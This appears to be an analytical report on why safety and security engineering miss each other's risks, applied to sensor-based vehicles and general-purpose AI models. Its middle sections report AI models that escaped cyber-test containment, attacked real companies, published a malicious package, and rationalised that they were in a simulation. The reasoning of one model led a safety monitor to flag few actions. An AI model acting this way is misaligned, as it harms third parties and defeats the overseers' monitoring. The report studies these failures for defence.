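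Safety engineers most likely miss correlated failures between neural networks because they don't know enough about machine learning. They know that two sensors on one power supply can fail together, so they look for shared parts. But two networks from different suppliers may share no parts and still both be poor at recognising the same people. Differences in scope and vocabulary matter less, because a safety team that knew about this correlation would have good reason to include it in its analysis.

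### A safe stop that anyone can trigger

For most machines, stopping is the safe response to a fault, so the safety team has the truck stop whenever the camera and the lidar disagree or a camera image looks blocked. The team is willing to accept many unnecessary stops because each one wastes only a little time.

The rule also lets anybody near the truck halt it without a password, by making a sensor unreliable. A thief might halt it in an unwatched aisle, and someone who wants to hurt people might halt it where it blocks an escape route. Kolb and colleagues describe a similar attack on a building, in which an intruder sets off the fire alarm so that the fire safety system unlocks a door.

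Pavlitska and colleagues judged that implausible output, such as a false obstacle, has a fairly low impact on safety but presents a higher security risk, because attackers could use it to mislead the system without triggering its normal safety responses. A safety team working alone would put this weakness near the bottom of its list, and a security team would have no particular reason to look for it there.

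Events in San Francisco show that a stationary vehicle can be dangerous. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports the account of Sherman Watson, a passenger in a driverless Waymo car that two vandals attacked in May 2026. The car did not move for about ten minutes while they shattered the windscreen in front of him. Watson could not sound the horn or get customer service to drive the car away.

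According to the city's mayor, driverless cars had stopped in traffic lanes and were blocking important streets by the end of a fireworks show on 4 July. Many had also stopped during a power cut the previous December because they could not get through junctions without working traffic lights. Nobody attacked the cars on either occasion, but anyone planning to block a street could learn from these incidents that unusual conditions can stop many cars at once.

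Barmann does not explain why Watson's car stayed where it was. It may have been following a rule about people standing nearby, or the attack may have damaged it. The incident is good evidence that stopping can leave a passenger in danger, but it does not indicate what Waymo's analyses had considered.

Of the five omissions, this one depends most on team structure. Both teams understand the words, and no special knowledge of neural networks is necessary. The safety team has recorded the stop as a safety measure, and the security team has recorded a halted fleet as a loss of availability. To find the conflict, somebody has to compare the two entries. *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2025) uses car brakes to explore such conflicts. According to the paper, engineers often do the two analyses separately, which can produce security features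 that compromise safety, or requirements that no design can satisfy together. In companies, such conflicts can stay hidden until late in a project.

This problem already exists without a learned component, but a learned component makes it worse. A camera or a colleague can watch an ordinary stop button because it is in a known place, but a detector that stops the truck when its confidence is low can be triggered from anywhere in its field of view.

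### Documented cases and plausible argument

Most of the argument so far is reasoning about a hypothetical truck, supported by measurements of detectors and the wording of standards. A documented case would need a real system with a learned component, separate hazard and threat analyses of that system, and evidence that both analyses missed an interaction.

*Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a comparison of analyses. The researchers studied a group of vehicles then being developed to carry material underground in a mine. People could drive some of them by remote control from above ground. The researchers did a preliminary hazard analysis under IEC 62061, the standard for machine controls. They then widened the system description to include outside connections and people with malicious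 intent, and repeated the analysis.

The second analysis found new hazards and new ways to reach known ones, "quite easily" according to the researchers. The first analysis missed them because it did not count their root causes as failures. This is evidence that analysts miss hazards when their scope is narrow, but it is limited because Hänninen and colleagues do not say how many new hazards they found, and they were testing their own proposal. They also mention no learned component and did not check whether a separate threat analysis would have found the same hazards.

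| Source | System | Learned component | Comparison of a separate analysis with a wider one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Simulated braking for pedestrians | Yes | None; the safety case leaves out attacks on purpose |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Camera perception for automated cars, in general | Yes | None; only the joint analysis exists |
| Hänninen and colleagues | Mine vehicles in development | None mentioned | Yes; the wider analysis found more hazards |
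| Barmann | Waymo's driverless cars in service | Yes | None; the article reports incidents |

None of the four meets all the conditions. Pavlitska and colleagues state that neither kind of analysis alone fully covers the failures of neural networks, and their results make this plausible. But they acknowledge that their ratings are their own judgement, and they did not first ask separate teams to analyse the same system.

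The five omissions have different kinds of support. The exclusion of attacks from safety analysis is documented in both ISO 21448 and the SMIRK safety case. Correlated misses have been measured in detectors, but it is an inference that safety teams overlook them. The other three omissions are plausible, and engineers can check each on their own system in an afternoon. Companies rarely publish their hazard logs or threat analyses, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence of how often omissions occur.

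### Money and skills

Teams may miss interactions because they lack money and expertise, rather than because of the divides between the fields. The interviews and surveys partly support this explanation, since security budgets were tight and few safety practitioners knew how to analyse threats. In the survey by Gleirscher and Nyokabi, about a third of the answers about how people in the field view safety described it as important but secondary, or as a tedious obligation, and a field viewed that way will not get much money for extra analysis.

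If teams miss interactions because they lack money and skills, a capable team with enough time should find them even within its normal scope. But if they miss them because their scope is too narrow, the same team should find more once its scope is widened.

The mine study fits the second prediction, since the same researchers found more hazards with a wider scope. However, they brought security knowledge to the second analysis, so the study does not completely separate the effect of scope from that of skill. SMIRK is also evidence against lack of skill as the only explanation. Its ten-person team came from a research institute, a university and four companies, and produced a far more thorough safety case than most small suppliers could afford, but left out attacks because the standard did.

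Skills matter for the camera and the pair of detectors. A change of scope will not help a team that does not know that a picture can mislead an intact network, or that two separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes. Training or hiring would probably help such a team more than a new standard would. Money alone would do little about the prank with the sheet or the safe stop, because two well-funded teams could each finish their own list without anyone being asked to compare the two lists.

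Scarce money and narrow scope also reinforce each other. Hänninen and colleagues observe that companies tend to concentrate on getting approval from certification authorities rather than on staying safe under all conditions, including attack. A company with little to spend will do the analysis its certificate requires and then stop. A smaller budget therefore leaves more analysis undone, and the scope of the standard determines which analysis is left out.

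## Do developers of general-purpose AI models have the same divide?

Unlike the truck's detector, which does one job, a general-purpose AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT can draft a letter, explain a medical test or run programs on a computer. Developers of these models also talk about safety and security, but they divide the two differently from engineers, and sometimes in several ways at once.

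### Two research communities

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the broad use of "AI safety" to discussions from the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. People worried that a flaw in such a machine's goals or an unforeseen interaction might lead it to harm humanity. Human attackers played little part in these discussions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues brought the term closer to existing technology in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper dealt with accidents in machine learning and treated security as a separate but closely related field.

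Security researchers, meanwhile, studied how to attack models. The attacks Qi and colleagues list include slightly altering inputs to cause errors, adding false entries to training data, and extracting private data from a trained model.

American research funding reflected the split between safety and security. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe systems left out adversaries, while GARD, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA, funded defences against them. The American standards institute NIST also lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It points developers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to its own cybersecurity framework for security.

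Researchers disagree about which field contains the other. Some place many security problems under AI safety, and at least one security specialist does the reverse. Qi and colleagues propose keeping both terms and comparing the fields by what they protect, whom or what they protect it from, how they frame a problem, and how law and government treat them. Most of these comparisons match distinctions that engineers already make. The first matches their distinction by direction of harm, the second their distinction by cause, and the third largely matches the difference between estimating a probability and looking for the worst case.

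Qi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how different uses of the term "AI safety" could affect legislation. If academics call for a law on "AI safety" and assume the term includes attacks, policymakers who use it more narrowly may write a law that leaves attacks out. Qi and colleagues do not name a law where this has happened.

### Where misuse belongs

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Under these definitions, it is a safety problem if a model gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a security problem if somebody uses a carefully worded prompt to get past its filters and obtain malicious code.

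The definitions work less well when someone misuses a model just by asking it for help. Suppose a thief asks a model how to open the truck's service port without leaving a trace, and the model explains. The harm is hard to call unintended, because the thief intends it, but the thief has not attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations either. This gap is awkward for general-purpose models because they can help many kinds of people with many kinds of tasks.

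The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues cite, defines safety to include preventing people from using AI for "nefarious purposes". It reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The same event can therefore be a safety problem under one definition and a security problem under another.

| Event | Engineering, by cause | Lin and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report* |
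|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives wrong medical advice | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A user tricks a model into writing malicious code | Security | Security | Safety, as malicious use |
| A user asks openly for help with a crime and gets it | Security | Unclear | Safety, as malicious use |
| A thief copies the model's files | Security | Security | Security |

A safety engineer who moved from a carmaker to an AI company could therefore find that the safety staff spend much of their time trying to stop criminals from misusing the company's models.

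### Safety and the designer's intent

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to the way AI developers often equate safety with alignment, which means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf argues that alignment is what engineers call a system requirement, a statement of what the people behind a system want it to do. Safety work starts from the harm a system could do to others, even when it does what its designers wanted, so evidence of alignment is not enough to show that a system is safe.

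Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car with a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in sharply before every turn meets the system requirement but breaks the safety requirement.

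The second part of the argument concerns threat modelling, the AI field's usual name for threat analysis. Threat modelling looks for ways a system's surroundings could harm the system, so Khlaaf considers safety methods more suitable for studying how the system could harm its surroundings. For example, a recruitment model could unfairly reject older applicants without anyone having broken in or changed a file, and a threat analysis of the model could be complete without mentioning those applicants.

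Khlaaf recommends starting from a method such as MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard with the grid of likelihoods and severities. A developer would first have to describe the conditions in which the system should work properly. The team that analysed the truck could do this in a page. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that, in Khlaaf's view, nobody can evaluate its safety until somebody narrows them down. Developers have partly avoided this problem by rating a model's abilities instead of its uses. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for "critical" ability in cyberattacks.

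OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes alignment as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight", which is close to the definition Khlaaf criticises. But OpenAI also expects alignment to make harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, so in practice the term now covers some of what Khlaaf would call safety.

The point about threat modelling holds for the recruitment model but is too strong as a general rule. Car security engineers already rate the injuries an attack could cause, and Khlaaf accepts that a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one.

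### Does a jailbreak matter if the answer is useless?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model break its developer's rules. Critics of jailbreak research often cite the example of asking a model how to build a bomb. They say the answers are too naive and impractical to endanger anyone. This is a good objection under Khlaaf's definition of safety, which is about harm to others.

Qi and colleagues reply that a security engineer should protect the safeguard too. If an attacker can break it, security has failed, regardless of what the model then says about bombs. Studying such failures while they are fairly harmless prepares developers for models whose answers would be dangerous. They add that a jailbreak does not make a safeguard worthless, because the training may still prevent a lot of accidental harm. They would measure the safeguard's performance separately with and without an attacker.

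In 2024 this reply depended on a forecast that models would become more dangerous. For cyberattacks, the forecast has come true. In an alignment assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems while running without their usual safeguards. One of its released models has classifiers, which are programs that check for prohibited cyber activity and block it. Anthropic found that these classifiers would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. A jailbreak that defeated them would remove a protection against something models have already done. Counting jailbreaks still would not show how much harm each one could cause, so a developer would also need a risk assessment of the kind Khlaaf proposes.

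### What governments mean by security

The British government said that its renamed AI Security Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and other crimes. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The department assigned it to evaluate demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

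Both governments therefore use "security" largely to mean national security and public protection. A security engineer who checked only confidentiality, integrity and availability would find nothing wrong if a model gave someone useful advice on a nerve agent.

The British institute still studies how models behave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the institute reported on 4 August 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Many AI researchers would call this a safety finding, though the institute has "security" in its name.

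The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a single chapter called "Safety and Security" for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to one framework for both subjects, but the chapter sets out safety measures and security measures in separate commitments. The security measures deal mainly with people who might steal a model or gain unauthorised access to it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's "safety and security practices" fit the code and a Californian law. Covering safety and security in one document makes them easier to compare, though separate teams could still write the two parts.

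### Models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and a later search found a fourth.

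All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and took credentials and data | Recognised that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise |
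| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, which 15 real systems installed | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded at first that the internet was a replica, but later stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |

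These events are hard to classify. For the companies whose systems the models entered, each was an intrusion and so a security incident. For Anthropic, each was a safety incident if classified by the direction of harm, because its own system harmed others. Lin and colleagues' boundary does little to settle the classification, because their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. No adversary of that kind was involved, but the models used hackers' methods.

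Developers have extended "security" to cover containing their own models. OpenAI uses it for measures that limit what its models "can access or affect", which an engineer who separates safety from security by the direction of harm would call safety. Anthropic writes that its security work now has to deal both with people who might steal its models and with models that might break out of its systems.

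### The open connection

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company whose test environment it was using. Neither company knew about the mistake until Anthropic's review in July. Anthropic says careful checks of the connections before the tests and monitoring during the tests would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

The models ran without the usual classifiers because the tests were meant to measure everything they could do. Anthropic notes that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". IEC TR 63069 lets safety engineers make the same kind of assumption about security measures. In these tests the assumption was false, and Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

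Starting in early April, before its July review, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by other companies.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It now asks its partners to check before every test that the environment has no internet connection, to monitor each run live, and to confirm that the exercise can be solved. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. Such claims gave the model a reason to doubt evidence that it was online, whereas an instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

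### The models' behaviour

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, in their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the internet as part of a simulation. It revised this view in September and now thinks the models showed what it calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

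The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, it was much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than it had been during the incident. Anthropic concluded that in July it had too readily accepted what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

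The incidents also support Khlaaf's point about intent. The models harmed people outside the exercise by pursuing the task they had been given.

The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. In a later simulation, where the only solution lay outside the permitted area, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. The review's figure depends on how often a test went wrong in a way that gave the model an opportunity to cause harm. In the simulation, an automated auditor created that opportunity every time and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure measures how often models behave this way in ordinary use, and a safety case that quoted only the review's figure would be badly misleading.

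The investigation also found that the model's behaviour could weaken a measure meant to contain it. Anthropic uses another AI model to search records for dangerous actions. When this monitor could read Claude Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Testing the monitor only on models that reason honestly would not have revealed this.

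Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. It has since added more of these exercises to its training and added simulations based on the incidents to its pre-release tests.

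### Alerts and shutdowns at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, before the Hugging Face incident became public, to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. That decision alone does not show whether they lacked security knowledge, information about the models or time.

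By August, OpenAI had begun sending the most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams together. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also isolated its research computers more strictly and began requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

Another incident tested the new arrangements on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Detection worked this time, so better cooperation over alerts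 would not have fixed the main fault, which was the failed shutdown. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models while it tested repairs.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out containment measures for research, alignment tests for use by its own staff, and protections against both misuse and misalignment for public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training now takes place without an internet connection and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

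OpenAI has also borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by reward) run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases like those in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment, so a single safety case would have to address both the safeguards around the model and the model itself.

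### Who investigated what

OpenAI used different outside specialists for different questions about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings and identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, assessed the models' behaviour. This resembles the division between security and safety engineers, although OpenAI used the behavioural assessment in its own analysis.

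Anthropic reviewed the first three incidents with Irregular, which also began its own investigation. Anthropic's September assessment deals mainly with the models' behaviour, while its August post covers most of the changes to the test environment. The company therefore separated the two subjects in its publications, but this is weak evidence about how its staff work. It attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with another company and shortcomings in training and testing, none of which implies that its own safety and security teams failed to talk to each other.

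METR has also agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. Under the agreement, it can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. METR could therefore ask the people who arranged the tests and the people who study the models what each group had assumed about the other's work.

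## What has been tried to bring the two disciplines together, and does it work?

Attempts to bring safety and security engineers together have changed their vocabulary, the way companies organise them, or both. Researchers have described many of these attempts in detail but have tested few, and those mostly on small examples.

### A shared glossary, a translation or two sets of terms

The most obvious answer to the vocabulary problem is one glossary for both fields. SafSec, a method for certifying safety and security together, bases both analyses on a single term, "loss". It defines a loss as a system state that could lead to an undesired effect outside the system, but many readers would take the word to mean the damage itself, a problem identified in a review by Fenn that Johnson (2020) cites in *Assuring Safety and Security*. If an attacker raised the truck's detection threshold, that would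 be a loss under SafSec before anybody was hurt. Fenn called common terms a significant first step but "undoubtedly not sufficient". A new shared term can also become a third meaning alongside the two existing ones instead of replacing them.

A second approach is to let each field keep its own documents and translate between them. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, propose software that turns a safety argument into the beginnings of an attack tree. They object to a single model for both fields because safety engineers would have to develop deep security analyses and security engineers would have to work with fault trees, and neither group is trained for those tasks.

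A third approach keeps each discipline's terms and specifies what the teams must tell each other. Johnson encourages teams to write a dictionary with separate safety and security definitions, provided that everyone understands how the terms relate. In an example about an insulin pump, the dictionary uses Guide 51's definition of "risk" but defines the likelihood of an attack separately. This is because the likelihood of an attack is a subjective estimate, whereas the likelihood of a fault may come from the records of similar devices. For the truck, the dictionary could have two entries for "integrity" and a note that signing the detector's file satisfies only one of them.

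The third approach seems the most practical for a company, because it doesn't have to wait for a standards committee to change a definition. It also avoids the weakness of translation, which can only carry over what someone has already written down. But it leaves more work to the engineers, who have to consult the dictionary and notice when a word has changed its meaning.

### From a safety argument to an attack tree

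Nigam and colleagues demonstrate their translation on an airbag. The safety argument covers two hazards: the airbag may fail to inflate in a crash, or it may inflate without one. To prevent the second, a component called a voter compares a crash sensor with a gyroscope and inflates the airbag only if both indicate a crash.

Engineers first label each hazard with its impact, the component it concerns, and a guide word for how it could come about, such as "trigger", "stopping", "delay" or "manipulation". The software then turns the hazards into attackers' goals and the safety measures into possible targets. In the airbag example, the safety argument includes the voter only as protection against accidental inflation. The attack tree lists it under both goals, because an attacker who disables the voter also stops the airbag from inflating in a crash. Engineers could easily miss that the safety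 measure creates a new target if they analysed safety and security separately.

The security engineers extend the tree, add countermeasures and send their conclusions back. The safety argument includes three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A weight, w, represents how much security matters to the safety of the item. In the paper's example, w is 2, so the update divides two of the numbers by 3 (1 + w) and adds the amount removed to the third.

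| Result of the security work | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Nobody has assessed security | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| The security risk is acceptable | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| The security risk is unacceptable | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The second row is the most useful because a missing threat analysis makes the safety argument much more uncertain, whereas IEC TR 63069 lets a safety team assume that security works. The third row has a flaw. If the disbelief of 0.20 came from poor test results for crouching workers, a good threat analysis would cut it to 0.07, although the detector would be no better at finding them. Nigam and colleagues present this formula as a simple illustration and expect others to replace it. A better formula would keep doubts about accidents separate from doubts about attacks.

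Their software can also search for conflicting requirements. In another example, an emergency door must unlock when a fire detector gives a signal, but must stay locked unless the person at the door has identified themselves. A logic program finds that these requirements conflict when there is a fire and nobody has identified themselves. The proposed solution is to keep the door locked only when there is no fire signal. This removes the conflict, but an intruder can now open the door by setting off the fire detector. The proposed process therefore requires the security team to examine the solution too. The two teams pass their results back and forth until the remaining risk is acceptable.

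The evidence for the translation is limited. Nigam and colleagues report that other researchers used the guide words to find a real security flaw in airbag devices, so the words can help people who know what to look for. The full process is supported only by worked examples, and some of the software was still unfinished in 2018. An attack tree made from a safety argument also leaves out whatever the safety team left out, such as the theft of the workers' pictures, until a security engineer adds it.

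### One team or two

A merged team can avoid duplicate work. Engineers often add a check value to a message to detect accidental corruption, and a cryptographic code to detect tampering. The cryptographic code also detects corruption, so the check value may be unnecessary, as Nigam and colleagues point out. Separate teams could each add their own check without noticing the overlap.

The main argument against merging the disciplines is that security becomes secondary to safety. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles*, an opinion article, describes this problem in the car industry. In many companies, the same engineers handle both and assume that a safe vehicle must be secure. Product security is typically funded from the safety budget, and safety sometimes takes priority when the two conflict. The article recommends separating product security from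 safety and managing it with office and factory security.

The article gives no figures, but the danger is plausible because interviewees in several industries described security as the weaker field. But the proposed solution could create the opposite problem. Moving the truck's security engineers to a separate unit, like the IT units at the chemical sites, might protect their budget but would take them further from the people who design the brakes.

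The argument against separate teams is that conflicts stay hidden, as they did at some of the Japanese suppliers, and may become expensive to fix. A merged team would find more of these conflicts, but would still have to settle them. *Five Major Reasons Why Safety and Security Haven't Married (Yet)* (Amorim, Schneider and colleagues, 2015) describes several that exist however the teams are organised. For example, safety engineers like widely used components because their faults are well known, but security engineers may distrust them because their designs are often public and one weakness affects every product that contains them. Safety engineers must also reduce any unacceptable risk, whereas companies often treat spending on security as a business decision. A merged team with one budget would have to decide which rule applies to an attack that could injure someone.

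People trained in both fields would help under either arrangement, but there are few of them. Johnson and Kelly add that a specialist in one field is unlikely to have the authority to judge effects in the other, and may be overconfident when trying. A short course could increase that overconfidence if it taught safety engineers just enough about security that they stopped asking for help. Teaching each side what to ask the other would be more useful, along with giving a few people both the deeper training and the authority to settle disputes.

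Holding fixed meetings between separate teams is a compromise that keeps a security manager and a security budget in place while making the teams compare their work regularly. Its success depends on who attends and what they bring. Johnson and Kelly note that security teams are often much smaller than safety teams and may not be able to attend as many meetings. Information can also flow in only one direction. Johnson found that DO-326A, a security standard for aircraft, mostly passes information from safety to security, with no explicit flow back.

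### A three-stage proposal for suppliers

*Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams* combines separate teams with gradual integration. Tahara and colleagues propose three stages that depend on how experienced a company is:

1. A small task force of safety and security staff assesses both kinds of risk at the same time and reports directly to management.
2. The department responsible for safety, such as the quality department, takes on security as well. It writes standards for the whole company and trains staff in both fields.
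3. A new unit directly under management sets policy across departments and works with suppliers and outside organisations. The quality department continues to do the daily work.

When the teams disagree, they take the matter to a shared forum, where they first describe their experiences and worries, then write them down as proposals or diagrams that both sides understand. They combine these with company records, such as reports of earlier incidents, and try out the solution. Tahara and colleagues took this cycle from a theory of how organisations turn personal experience into shared knowledge.

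Their interviewees disagreed about how far integration should go. An interviewee at one company wanted top management to push both fields forward across the organisation. At another company, which already had a policy of starting threat analysis at the planning stage, an interviewee preferred to keep daily work separate but make it easy for the teams to consult each other. They also wanted a clear organisational structure and staff with other expertise, including law. An interviewee at a third company doubted that attitudes would change unless laws or standards forced them to. Where the quality department already handled both fields, people worried that security requirements would get lost and that management support was weak.

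The first stage is the strongest part of the proposal because assessing safety and security risks together should reveal more conflicts, and a forum for conflicts is of little use if nobody notices them. The second stage is riskier because it puts security inside a safety-minded department, which worried some interviewees. The third stage adds a unit with enough authority to protect security, but a company that runs out of money or interest after the second stage won't get that protection. It might be better to give security its own route to management from the start.

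Tahara and colleagues say they used their interviews to examine the framework's effectiveness. The interviews support their account of the problem but contain no report that any company has tried the three stages.

### How the Safety-Security Assurance Framework works

Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) is a more detailed version of fixed meeting points. The teams keep their own methods and experts but exchange information at planned times, called synchronisation points. Johnson's thesis divides the technical work into five steps:

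1. The teams meet to agree on goals, a dictionary and the synchronisation points. They do not need to know every detail they will want from each other, but the safety team, for example, should know when it will need security results.
2. Each team plans its own analysis, lists the information that each task requires, and records anything missing.
3. Each team builds its own argument that the system is safe or secure, and connects the claims to the evidence.
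4. The teams meet at the synchronisation points and link entries in one analysis to entries in the other. They then have to argue that they have dealt with each risk that passes between the two fields.
5. When something changes, the teams follow the links to find the claims it affects.

For the truck, the fourth step would link "an intruder installs a false detector" in the threat analysis to "the truck brakes too late" in the hazard analysis. If a researcher later found a way to forge the supplier's signatures, the security team could follow the link to the safety claim that needed review, but they would still have to decide whether to stop the trucks or install a patch.

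Johnson illustrates this with weaknesses disclosed in an insulin pump in 2016. The pump sent its messages unencrypted, and its weak pairing with a remote device allowed an attacker to trigger a dose. Johnson's model links malicious commands in an attack tree to the same event in a fault tree, so the weaknesses would cast doubt on the claim that the manufacturer had dealt with excessive doses. Johnson built the model after the weaknesses were public, so the example explains the method but does not show that it would have helped the manufacturer.

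The information that safety and security teams exchange depends on the project. For a European railway signalling project, Johnson proposed that the safety team tell the security team which assets matter most and what would happen if they were lost. The security team would add to the hazard records, update them after its own analysis, and supply evidence that its measures control the hazards.

In the fourth step, a list of questions helps the teams find links. It covers eight subjects, including timing, trust, recovery, and how the system behaves when it fails. The questions on failure include what the system does to fail safely and what it does to fail securely. Answering these two questions for the truck should reveal that anyone can trigger a safe stop by interfering with a sensor. The questions about backup components might lead the teams to ask whether one object could hide a person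 from both detectors, but only if someone present knew that neural networks can share weaknesses.

The framework also requires support from outside the two teams. Directors need to set a policy for coordinating safety and security, and project managers need to provide people, time and ways of sharing information before work begins. Engineers then have to consider how far they can trust each result, including whether the people who produced it were competent. For example, a company cannot credibly claim that a security expert checked the links if its hiring policy prevents it from employing one.

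Johnson acknowledges that SSAF adds work and documents, can create a false sense of security, and still needs some people who understand both fields. The number of links can also grow quickly, since 30 hazards and 50 threats make 1,500 possible pairs. Johnson sensibly suggests starting with the most severe entries, but a team that runs out of time before reaching the moderate hazards could miss one that should be rated higher. In one of Johnson's own examples, the loss of access to patient data was only a moderate hazard until its link to malware suggested a higher rating.

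### How Johnson evaluated the framework

Johnson tested parts of SSAF in several small studies.

| Subject | Who applied the framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator | Johnson, followed by a workshop with 12 inspectors | The two documents had little in common on trade-offs and coordination |
| A code of practice on cybersecurity and safety | Johnson, using 611 public comments | Commenters most often discussed ideas of risk, followed by trade-offs |
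| Railway signalling | Johnson | Six synchronisation points |
| Investigations after a cyber incident | Johnson | Seven synchronisation points |
| Requirements in IEC 61508 and the Common Criteria | Johnson | Links between requirements on subjects such as timing |
| An infusion pump with AI | A student intern | Links from four attack paths to hazards |
| Decoys that mislead attackers | Another researcher | Links within security only |

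The nuclear study came closest to consulting the framework's intended users. The inspectors' feedback was mostly positive, and they valued regular contact between the fields, but they warned that SSAF depends on people's communication skills and could overload small projects. Johnson compared the guidance and found it unclear what a plant should do if its safety procedure requires it to stop and its security procedure requires it to continue.

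The railway study is weaker evidence of cooperation. The project's head of safety found the analysis informative but said that security staff needed to be involved. Johnson therefore showed that one person could identify sensible points for the two teams to meet, but not that the teams would agree on them or attend.

Johnson did most of the work in these studies and trained the two people who independently applied the linking method. The results show that people can use parts of the framework in several industries, but not that it leads to safer products. Johnson does not claim to have tested it on a full industrial project.

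### Comparing joint with separate analysis

Johnson describes a better test, in which two teams would analyse the safety and security of a system, one with SSAF and the other with a different method. Johnson did not have the resources for this in the thesis, and simulated separate teams instead.

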